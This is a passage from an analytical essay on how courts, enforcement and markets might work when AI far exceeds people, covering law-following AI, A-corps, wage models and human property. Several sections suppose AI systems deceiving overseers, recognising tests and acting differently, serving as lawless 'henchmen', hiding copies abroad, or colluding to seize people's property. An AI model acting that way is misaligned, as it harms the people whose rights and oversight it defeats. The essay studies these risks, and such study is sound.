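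Kolt describes several ways that far more capable AI lawmakers could damage the rule of law. They might change rules faster than people could learn them, or write opinions that no person could follow. They might set standards of care that only another AI system could meet, such as guarding against more risks than a person could manage. Rules that adjusted to each case in real time would hardly be law, since nobody could know in advance what they required. AI could also strengthen the rule of law by making rulings more consistent. A pensioner would be better off with a consistent court than with a tired judge, provided she could still find out what the law was before she signed anything.

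An appeal would protect her much less if every court relied on the same AI model. A few companies make the leading models, so the lawyers on both sides, the trial judge's assistant and the appeal judge's assistant might all be versions of one model. If it misread a common clause in insurance contracts, all four could make the same mistake. Kolt calls this a "legal monoculture". Galanter's insurer had to spend years choosing cases to get favourable rulings, but the developer of such a model might shift the law in an afternoon, possibly without meaning to.

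AI systems could also write the rules that govern them. A system that drafts financial regulations, for example, might make them lenient towards the kind of online trading that it or other AI systems do. Kolt sees a small precedent in the document that guides the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, because several Claude models contributed to it at the company's invitation and in many cases supplied the first draft. Laws meant to restrain AI would offer weak protection if people needed AI to write them and couldn't tell what it had left out.

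### When an AI system is the defendant

A pensioner who needs to sue over something an AI system did would first have to find out which system did it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems and a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist. The other systems say they stayed within his instructions, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

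Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that a court might need. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can be held responsible. This would be enough if the AI system did what its owner wanted and the owner could pay. "Thick" identity identifies the AI agent itself, as something with lasting and coherent goals that the law can punish or reward. Courts would need it when no person had ordered, approved or known about the harmful act, and especially when the system had aims of its own, because punishing the wrong agent would deter nobody.

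Even if a court identifies the AI system responsible for a harm, punishing it may not work. The court could fine the system, ban it from some activities, or order it altered or deleted. Kolt points out that developers and users have little reason to build systems that the law can easily punish, that people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and that the threat of punishment may not affect a system as it would a person. Prison frightens people because they have one body and a limited number of years. A system with 1,000 copies working towards the same goal might lose only a thousandth of its capacity if a court deleted one.

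Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Only an agent holding the company's digital certificate could sign contracts or spend money in its name, so every official act could be traced to a registered human owner. The company would also hold the money and computing power that its AI managers need. This would give the managers a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and to avoid lawsuits that could make them lose those resources. Companies that let in disloyal agents would tend to lose their assets and disappear.

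The A-corp proposal treats an AI system much as the law treats a firm, by threatening something it needs rather than appealing to guilt. It shares a weakness of company law, since an A-corp with £10,000 could risk doing £1 million of damage and lose only the £10,000. Compulsory insurance would help. The proposal also depends on AI systems being unable to get computing power elsewhere, because a system with a hidden copy on a server abroad would have much less to fear from an English court.

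Some harmful behaviour might break no law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions that are harmless when people take them can do damage when capable systems take them very quickly or in huge numbers. It adds that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagines giving a system all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much money as it legally can. He expects it to find loopholes, some so far beyond human understanding that nobody would notice their use.

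### Who carries out a judgment

Even a judge who understood everything would need other people to enforce a ruling. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depend on the executive to carry out their decisions. The US marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The Cherokee won in the Supreme Court, but the army still drove them from their land.

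In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Dwight Eisenhower sent in the army and took command of the Guard. Guardsmen who had blocked the students in early September were protecting them by the end of the month. The court's order took effect because the president chose to enforce it and the soldiers obeyed him.

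The law also expects soldiers and officials to refuse clearly unlawful orders. In October 1956, Israeli border police received orders to shoot anyone outside after a new curfew in a group of Arab villages, although many villagers were at work and had not heard about it. Officers in several villages let people go home, but at Kafr Qasim the police followed the order and killed nearly 50 people, including women and children. Human refusal saved many lives that evening, but it was unreliable. An Israeli court convicted eight of the men and ruled that soldiers must disobey an order so plainly unlawful that it seems to fly a black flag. Their punishment was light, and all eight were free within about three years.

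Even if officials rarely refuse unlawful orders, the possibility of refusal can still be a strong safeguard when a plan needs many of them. Suppose a plan requires 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is only about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI system do the same jobs, with the same 10% chance of refusing, but always decide alike, the chance is 90%. Real officials influence one another, and a ruler can replace the ones who object, so the difference would often be smaller. But replacing people takes time and makes the plan harder to keep secret.

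*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that AI could let powerful people defy the courts without needing other people's cooperation. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to their principals and treat the law only as a risk to manage. A henchman breaks the law whenever its principal's expected gain exceeds his expected loss, and the threat of being jailed or sued itself does not deter it. An aspiring dictator with enough henchmen could ignore a court's ruling because he would not need the help of anyone who might object.

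The same problem could affect people no dictator has heard of. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will go blind without daily medicine. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. Under American law, the prisoner could sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. The medical staff would not be liable, because the AI had deceived them. In states where the government is immune from such suits, he would have nobody to sue. A legislature could close this gap by making the state pay for any harm its AI systems cause, however capable they are, but the threat of damages would still not deter the systems themselves.

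AI could also make law enforcement too thorough. Police now detect only a small share of minor offences, and legislators set penalties with that in mind. If cameras catch one speeding driver in 100, a £100 fine costs speeders an average of £1 per offence, but with perfect detection it would cost them £100. Kolt worries that such enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible, and that the authorities might punish people who challenge a law before any court has heard their case. Whoever controlled the systems would also decide which laws to enforce and against whom. A government could follow the letter of the law while prosecuting its opponents for every minor offence and ignoring those of its allies.

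### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose legally requiring AI agents in important roles, especially in government, to be law-following. Such an agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse to break the law for them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that governments should verify that an agent is law-following before giving it any power. The proposal borrows from the law on human agents, who remain responsible for their crimes even when they act on orders.

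O'Keefe and colleagues also draw on an old dispute about why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about what will happen to him if he is caught. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that many people use legal rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that behave as Hart described, whether or not they have any inner commitment. They argue that there will always be bad men, but that people design AI agents and can decline to use the bad ones.

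Governments would have several ways to enforce the requirement. Courts could cancel an order that came from a henchman, or release people from a bad contract that a henchman had persuaded them to sign. The government's agents could refuse to deal with any agent that had not passed a test of whether it obeys the law. Manufacturers could build chips that run only certified agents.

Law-following AI, which O'Keefe first described in *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), is most useful when an AI system serves only a few people, because it gives other people's rights some weight against the wishes of whoever gives the orders. Without that constraint, a dictator's system could ignore a judge and still be doing exactly what the dictator wanted. A commenter on O'Keefe's piece objected that an AI system that did what people wanted would follow any good law anyway. That may be true of AI that serves everyone,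 but not of a system like the dictator's.

The system would need a way to decide what the law is. If it relied on its own judgment, it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the system to predict what a court would decide. It would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, because these affect whether an offender escapes punishment, not whether the act is legal. But many limits on the executive, including some of those that matter most in a struggle over power, never come before a court, so the system would have no ruling to predict.

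American presidents can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If a president declared an unlawful order lawful, an AI system that accepted his interpretation would give no protection against him. But a system that rejected it might be overruling an elected leader on a question about which lawyers reasonably disagree. If AI systems were far more capable than people, people might be unable to tell a justified refusal from the start of a takeover. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether requiring AI systems to refuse would intrude on the president's authority.

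Judges would gain power as well. A single district judge's ruling, even a mistaken one, might change the behaviour of every law-following AI system in the country overnight. Powerful people would therefore have more reason to influence the choice of judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a panel of district judges picked at random from around the country. This would make it harder to choose a friendly judge, but it would not help if one political party had appointed most district judges.

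A ruler who controls the legislature doesn't need to break the law. Louisiana's convention of 1898 took the vote from most Black citizens by legal means, and an AI registrar that followed the law perfectly would have turned them away more efficiently than human registrars did. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members and filled the chamber with stormtroopers. A law-following AI would have had to decide whether that law was valid, and many German judges and officials decided that it was. Some disobedience also helps bad laws to change, so O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that AI systems should follow every law without exception.

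Someone could also change the AI system instead of the law. A government that controls the developer could order it to retrain the model, and AI police officers that would have refused an order one day would carry it out the next. A ruler would need years of purges and recruitment to achieve the same with human officers. Requiring several rival bodies, such as a court, the legislature and the opposition, to approve any change would make this much harder, but it would also make it slower to correct a system that had misunderstood the law.

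Finally, people would need to know that the system actually followed the law. Kolt notes that current AI agents often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and that a far more capable agent might avoid obvious violations while committing others that nobody could detect. A system with its own aims might obey judges for years, until it had enough power to disobey them.

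## Markets: wages, purchasing power and ownership

A pensioner seldom needs a court to get bread. The baker sells it to her because she pays, and she can go to another shop if he overcharges. Neither has to like the other or understand the other's work, so markets might seem to work better than courts or parliaments when AI is far more capable than people.

But firms serve people who can pay. In the 1990s the maker of eflornithine, a drug that cures late-stage sleeping sickness, stopped producing it because the patients, mostly in rural Africa, had almost no money. In 2000 another company began selling the same compound in America as a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. The patients got a steady supply only in 2001, when doctors' groups and the World Health Organization persuaded the manufacturer to donate it.

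A person's influence in a market therefore depends on her purchasing power, which can come from wages, things she owns, or transfers such as a state pension. AI would affect each of these sources differently.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to keep finding work because of comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo published in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in what they give up to do each task.

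Suppose an AI system can draft 60 contracts or prepare 12 tax returns in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or prepare one return. In the time each takes to prepare a return, the system could draft five contracts and the person could draft one. If they trade at three contracts per return, both gain, because the person gets three contracts for an hour's work instead of one, and the system's owner gets a return for three contracts instead of five.

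If the system costs $6 an hour to run, it can prepare a return for 50 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than that for the one she finishes in an hour. In a ten-hour day she would earn at most $5. If food and rent cost $30 a day, she can't live on that, although she still has a comparative advantage in tax returns and gains from trade. If computer chips were so scarce that the system cost $240 an hour, she could earn up to $20 an hour for the same work.

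This largely settles a recurring argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the work people do. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum post, points out that unskilled workers have jobs today because skilled people can't be in two places at once, and argues that AI systems would face similar limits. A commenter replies that if robots cost a twentieth as much as people, any company that kept its human staff would go bankrupt. Both could be right, since people might keep their jobs by accepting a twentieth of their current pay. Another post, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, compares workers with horses. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

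### What would set the wage

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. (He discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.) In the simplest version, where all work is essential to growth, long-run output is

output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. People and computers now add to each other's output instead of multiplying it. More machines have usually made each worker more productive and so raised wages, but in this economy they would do nothing for wages. Labour's share of income would be H ÷ (Q + H). It would be a half when Q equals H, and 1% when Q is 99 times as large.

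That could take a long time. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match eight billion brains. But these estimates are very rough, and replacing an accountant may take much less computing power than imitating her whole brain.

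Restrepo argues that if people and AI specialised in different tasks, as countries do when they trade, the arrangement wouldn't last. If only people repaired power lines, for example, the supply of repairs would stay fixed while everything else grew, and repairs would become so valuable that somebody would automate them. People might keep work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance, but their pay would have a ceiling, because above a certain wage it would be cheaper to use AI.

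A second model, in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), puts the same ceiling on the wages of workers whom AI can replace. Employers pay either the worker's wage or the price of AI, whichever is lower, so cheaper AI eventually lowers the value of that work even for people still doing it.

Yet Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle move to a region without AI and produce as much as they used to, so employers in a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much in total. Individual workers' wages could still fall sharply. The argument also fails if the region needs land or energy that AI companies want too. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both, and that even if it didn't, wages and income from land would still rise combined. But workers who own no land would receive none of the income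 from it.

Land and energy are central to Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which uses a standard formula for output:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where A is now the level of technology, L is labour, K is machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AI multiplied the effective workforce by 1,000 and nothing else changed, wages would fall by about 94%. If machines and buildings also grew 1,000-fold, wages would fall by only half, and technology would have to become twice as productive to restore them.

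Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers died and the survivors' labour became scarcer. But AI workers don't eat, so their numbers could keep growing after human wages had fallen too low to live on.

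Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The shorter forecast depends mainly on whether AI multiplies much faster than factories, roads and railways, and very little on the physical limits to technology. He stresses that he is not predicting starvation, since people could have other income.

Workers might get little warning from their wages before AI replaces them. Restrepo finds that if each step of automation depends on better software, pay in an occupation can rise while AI takes over some of its tasks, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Pay then drops suddenly when AI can do the last one. A well-paid radiologist who works alongside AI therefore can't infer from her salary that her job is safe.

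### Wages and jobs so far

Workers' share of American business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The Bureau had earlier reported 52.8% for the second quarter, but the government then revised the underlying data, so the two figures don't show a recovery. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' share of national income, which fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in late 2025, while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%.

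AI can't have caused most of the fall in labour's share of American income. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis, quoted in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026), found that the share had already reached its lowest level since the Great Depression in 2022, and that it was also falling in other countries. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of factory work abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the fall since the pandemic resembled those around earlier recessions and occurred across all industries (S&P Global, 2026). If AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in the industries that use it most.

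Labor's share of output can fall even while pay rises. The newsletter writer econjared explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 2.1% and real hourly pay rose 1.0%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), so workers earned slightly more but received a smaller share of what they produced. The rest covers taxes, interest and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, as well as profit. Labor's share also includes chief executives' salaries, so it can hold steady while most employees do worse.

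Employment figures don't yet show mass replacement either. American employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, but unemployment was just 4.2% in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). The Tribune reports that layoffs that month were little changed at 1.6 million. Hiring may have slowed partly because there were fewer people to hire. UA.News cites an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers had fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025, as immigration policy tightened. National totals can also hide large losses in a few occupations.

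### Living on capital

People who couldn't earn a living might still live on dividends, interest and rent, as many retired people do. If people own the data centres, companies and land when AI takes over the work, the income from these assets could support them all.

The blogger Beren doubts that this would last, and compares people in that position to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, so they were ideally placed to finance the factories and railways. In the early 1870s, about 7,000 people still owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Many of their families kept their estates, but almost all lost their dominance.

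Beren thinks they lost it mainly because growth came from new kinds of capital. A manufacturer could start with one mill and a small loan, reinvest the profits and never need a duke's money. The duke could not have bought a share of every promising workshop in Lancashire, just as an ordinary investor today can't buy a share of every startup. The duke also knew what a field would yield to a farmer and could charge nearly all of it in rent, but he had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the manufacturer kept most of the gain. Even investors who pick the right company have limited control over its managers, and would have less if the managers were AI systems that understood the business far better than the investors did.

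Beren gives no figures for particular estates, and other things besides growth weakened their owners. Cheap American grain cut farm rents from the 1870s, Parliament raised taxes on large inheritances in 1894, and the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. Some families did extremely well, such as the Duke of Westminster's, which still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in central London. Land there became more valuable because other people had grown rich.

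A more important difference is that manufacturers could own their mills, while AI systems can't own anything today. If that doesn't change, the profits of every new company will still go to humans. This is why Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from Beren. They expect nearly everything to end up with the people who are richest when AI takes over the work, or with their heirs, provided they save a lot and invest boldly. Until now, new founders have broken up old fortunes, but if existing investors own the AI systems that found new companies, they will receive those fortunes too.

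If AI systems can own property, people as a whole may end up with a smaller share of wealth. If only people can own it, wealth may instead become concentrated among a few of them. Someone with an ordinary pension fund ends up with a smaller share in both cases.

### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Suppose that people's wealth grows by 5% a year, because they spend part of their returns and mostly own older businesses, while total wealth grows by 20% a year along with the economy.

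| Years from now | People's wealth, compared with today | Total wealth, compared with today | People's share, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 times | 6.2 times | 26% |
| 20 | 2.7 times | 38 times | 7% |
| 40 | 7 times | 1,470 times | 0.5% |

After 20 years, a pensioner who began with $100,000 would have about $265,000. If overall prices had not changed, she could buy 2.7 times as much of most things. AI would probably also make many goods cheaper, including medicines, clothes, films and legal advice, because companies could produce more of them whenever demand rose. Beren thinks almost everybody could live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrank towards zero.

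Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. If its price kept up with total wealth, a plot that costs $100,000 now would cost $3.8 million, and the pensioner's savings would buy 7% of it. She would be much better off had she bought the plot at the start. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts that prices will soar for anything later generations can't make more of, including land on Earth and authentic works of art.

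An ordinary house might not share in this. Trammell and Patel argue that most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, neither of which an automated economy needs. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They also estimate that natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and think this share could stay low until robot factories and solar panels start to fill the available land.

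Food could fall into either group. Farms and data centres both need land and energy. If AI companies could outbid farmers for them, food would become expensive even with perfect robots to grow it, and a person who had become richer by every other measure might struggle to afford food. This is how Barnett imagines wages falling below subsistence.

Political influence depends even more directly on relative wealth. If a pensioners' association and a group of AI companies spend the same amount on lobbying today, and the association's budget grows by 5% a year while the companies' grows by 20%, the companies will outspend the association 14 to one after 20 years, even though the association will have 2.7 times as much money as it has now. Spending more doesn't guarantee a win, as Elon Musk's candidates found in 2026, but both groups would be competing for the attention of the same few hundred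 legislators.

### People who own nothing

Someone who starts with no wealth gains nothing from growth, whether it is 5% or 20%. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Today, people with little or no wealth can save from their wages, and a young person who squanders an inheritance can earn more. Without wages, people could hardly start saving, and anyone who lost everything would probably never recover.

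Whole countries could face the same problem. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for most of the past 75 years, because foreign machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. But if a factory needs no workers, its owners have no reason to build it where wages are low. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but foreigners often own those too, including about half of South Africa's.

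Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on a long chain of assumptions. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, lists some of them, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, whether the rich earn higher returns, and who ends up paying a tax on capital. Astral Codex Ten points out that fortunes also shrink when heirs divide them or governments tax them, and adds that poor people could catch up by saving. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, somebody who saved half of a $50,000 universal income would have $25 million. At 20% a year, the same $25,000 would grow to only $30,000, and both examples assume that somebody pays her the $50,000 in the first place.

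### A universal income or a share of the capital

Restrepo suggests two ways to support people who can't live on wages. Governments could tax the owners of computing power to fund a universal income, or they could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out what it earns.

Either would become far more affordable if AI made the economy much larger. America's national income is roughly $30 trillion a year, so a 5% tax on it would fund annual payments of about $4,400 per person. If the economy grew 38-fold, the same tax would fund about $169,000 per person. Trammell and Patel add that governments could tax more heavily than now, because they would no longer need to leave people a reward for working hard.

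Collecting the money could get harder, though, because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes. She leaves her existing factories where they are and puts all her new investment in the low-tax country. At returns of 5% a year, she would have twice as much there as in the other country after roughly a decade, but at 100% she would reach that point within a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a tax coordinated across countries would work for long, and they are not confident that governments would manage it.

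A universal income is easy to take away, because a legislature can erode it by not raising it as prices rise. If prices rise 5% a year and the payment stays the same, it loses about half its value in 14 years. Most recipients would have no other income, and in an automated economy they could no longer threaten to strike if the government let the payment shrink.

Shares in people's own names are harder to take away, since a government would have to pass a law to seize them, and every owner would notice. Their value would also grow with the companies, without a new vote each year. Shares held by a public fund give people less protection. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a state fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the payment depended on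 the ordinary budget. Alaskans had no shares of their own, so their dividend was about as secure as any other government payment.

People can also lose shares without anybody seizing them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many citizens were poor and did not know what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply or handed them to funds that later collapsed. A few buyers gained control of valuable businesses. A ban on selling would prevent this, but somebody would still have to manage the shares. Native American landowners could not sell freely or dismiss their trustee, and the trustee lost track of their money. Owners would have some protection if they could move their shares between competing managers, as long as they or someone they trusted could compare the results.

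Companies could weaken small shareholders too. If citizens held 30% of an AI company and it doubled the number of shares by selling new ones cheaply to insiders, their stake would fall to 15%. The company could also move its best systems into a private subsidiary. That would continue an existing trend, since private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel.

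Shares handed out once would give nothing to children born later, whereas a universal income would reach them automatically. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances to give every baby some capital. The legislature would again have to make a decision every year, but cutting the grant would hurt only babies born after the cut. Everyone who had already received the capital would keep it as long as the law still protected property.

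## Whether far stronger AI systems would respect law and property

A savings account protects its owner only while somebody enforces her claim to it. If AI systems do most of the work, they will probably do most of the enforcing too. Suppose there are many such systems, all far more capable than people and each with its own aims. A pensioner might own a flat and some shares, but she would have no work to withhold and no way to defend them. Several writers think the AI systems might respect her property anyway, because they would need law and property to deal with one another.

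### Choosing a country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009. He had asked his students what sort of robots they wanted, and most preferred stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below people in status. Hanson thought people should instead judge a future among vastly abler robots as they would judge a country to retire in. A retiree wants low prices, some people she likes, and law that keeps thieves away. She doesn't look for sickly inhabitants, hardly cares how they answer surveys about their values, and doesn't need them to value her skills, because she won't be working. Hanson argued that if the robots dealt with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a rich society they barely understood.

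Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, gave another reason to care about law. Most people will never build an AI system, so they would have to take somebody else's word for its values. They could check whether a far more capable system keeps a simple rule by looking at what it did, but to check whether it acts on good values, they would have to redo its reasoning. People already control companies through rules they can check. An inspector can find out whether a firm gave its workers their breaks, but not whether its policy on breaks was the best one for everybody. So the gap between the pensioner and an AI system could stay bounded on whether her dividend arrived, even if it was radical on almost everything else.

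Hanson's comparison describes what people should want from AI systems better than it explains why the systems would provide it. British retirees in Spain bring money that Spaniards want, their own government can complain on their behalf, and they can go home if conditions worsen. People living among far more capable AI systems would have nowhere else to go. Engineers who could make robots obey the law might also be able to give them kinder values. Hanson's argument matters most if engineers can do neither reliably, because the robots would then need their own reasons to obey the law.

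### Law as a standing coalition

Grace tried to explain why a strong AI system might respect a weak person's property. In this account, law is a commitment, made in advance by everyone in a very large group, to side with the victim whenever one party tries to dominate another. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms all of them. An AI system that considered only one weak person might well take her property if it was worth more than the effort of taking it. Under law, she doesn't have to be strong, because anyone who robbed her would face the whole group.

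Grace gives two reasons why such a coalition might hold together even if its members were not human. One is that betrayal is hard to organise. A plotter has to recruit members who hold a majority of the group's power before anyone reports the plot, and each recruit has a reason to report it, since the group may punish even those who only kept quiet. If each recruit independently has a 2% chance of reporting, a plot that needs 200 recruits has less than a 2% chance of staying secret.

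The other reason is that robbing a minority sets a precedent. Afterward, the majority is a smaller group whose members all know that this works, and some of them will be in the next minority. Even if many members are confident that they would stay on the winning side, the plan can fail because the plotters also need support from members who are less sure.

Compassion and conformity also keep people from robbing the weak, and AI systems might have less of either. It is hard to tell how much these motives protect people now. Nobody conspires to rob left-handed people, but that could be because of law or ordinary decency. Grace suggests looking at people whom few others would mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks they usually fare much better than they would without law, though she had not studied the question closely. The treatment of the Cherokee and Black Southerners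 is evidence that the protection can fail badly. Grace counts a majority as breaking the law even when it passes a statute that permits theft from one group, so the coalition can collapse without anyone committing a crime.

On this account, people could be safe among AI systems that were each much stronger than any person, as long as enough strong systems upheld the law. The danger is having too few strong systems. If three systems held as much power as everyone else combined, they could plot far more easily than millions could. If each of the three had a 2% chance of leaking the plot, it would stay secret 94% of the time.

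Grace also warns against a clear dividing line between groups. When the line is clear, each member of the stronger side can expect the rest to join an attack, so nobody has to organise one in secret. A clear line also weakens the precedent set by robbing the other side, because robbing everyone across the line looks like a special case. She recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, with many friendships and business dealings between them. She thinks the worst design would give people and robots separate laws from the start.

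### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi illustrates the point about precedent with Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Dividing the property among all other Americans would give each about $3,000. Assadi accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they leave Alaskans' property alone mainly because seizing all of it without fair payment would destroy trust in property generally. Everyone would worry about being next. Even those who felt safe would find less to buy, because other people would stop working and investing.

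Assadi's historical evidence comes from Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917. He told Filan that industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%. The country was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain all of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were running farms and factories, whereas people in Assadi's scenario might produce nothing.

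Filan's main objection is that AI systems could agree to take property only from owners who do no useful work. Assadi replied that almost every AI system would expect to become useless one day. Suppose there are three generations of systems, and the oldest is the least capable. The oldest systems still earn wages and have savings, but they can see that newer systems will replace them. They will then be in the same position as a pensioner, so a rule that idle owners lose their property threatens them too. People could therefore live entirely on what they own and still be safe, because the systems most likely to retire next would want to protect retired owners.

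This depends on the systems caring about what happens to their property after they stop working. The paperclip-loving AI system of the standard thought experiment would still want its savings to buy paperclips, but a system that wanted only to do well at its present job might not mind losing its savings. Filan also suggested that designers might make AI systems easy to upgrade, so that they never became obsolete. Assadi asked why people couldn't upgrade themselves too, but Filan thought that would be harder because nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded.

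Assadi has another answer for systems that never expect to be replaced. Suppose the best systems do 60% of the work and weaker ones do the other 40%. If the best systems robbed people, the weaker ones might refuse to work or demand more pay. If the weaker systems' work became 6% more expensive, the loss would be 2.4% of output every year, in exchange for a one-time gain from the robbery.

Filan pointed out that conquest would tempt AI systems more than it tempts Americans, because an AI system could run copies of itself on captured computers, while an American couldn't copy himself by seizing land in Alaska. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own hardware. Filan expected owners to protect valuable computers better, and the two left the question open. The weaker systems' threat would protect the pensioner only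 if they were willing to use it on her behalf.

### What robbing people would gain

Fear of setting a precedent will deter AI systems from seizing people's property only if it outweighs what they would gain. Suppose people own 2% of all wealth and AI systems own the other 98%. If the systems seize people's share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, each one's holdings grow by 2 ÷ 98, or about 2%. If the seizure also raises each system's chance of losing everything by two percentage points, the expected gain disappears, and any larger increase in risk produces an expected loss.

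The added risk needed to deter the systems always equals the share that people own:

| People's share of wealth | Increase in AI systems' holdings if they seize it | Added risk of total loss at which seizure stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50 percentage points |
| 10% | 11% | 10 percentage points |
| 2% | 2% | 2 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 percentage points |

A smaller share of wealth would make people less worth robbing, though it seems bad for them in most other respects. Fear of setting a precedent would therefore protect people least while they still owned a great deal. This may not matter at first, because AI systems would also need people's work and have reason to fear their governments. The dangerous period would come if people lost those protections while they still held, say, a quarter of all wealth. No plausible fear of precedent would then be enough on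 its own to keep their property safe.

These figures leave out some losses. If the seizure frightened investors and lowered the value of everything by 3%, the systems would lose even if none of them was robbed. Seizing property might also mean fighting, and a weak group can do a lot of damage before it loses. But a small coalition could gain more per member. If systems with 20% of all wealth took people's 2%, their holdings would grow by 10%, and it would take an added risk of about nine percentage points to deter them. They would also have to overcome any resistance from the systems that received nothing.

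Suppose that every AI system regards people as a special case. Seizing their property might then raise each system's own risk by only 0.1 points, and the expected gain would be about 1.9%. The argument therefore depends on what precedent the systems think the seizure would set. If the precedent is that the strong may take from the useless, most of them should be afraid, because they will be useless later, but none need fear a precedent that AI systems may take from people, since no AI system will become a person.

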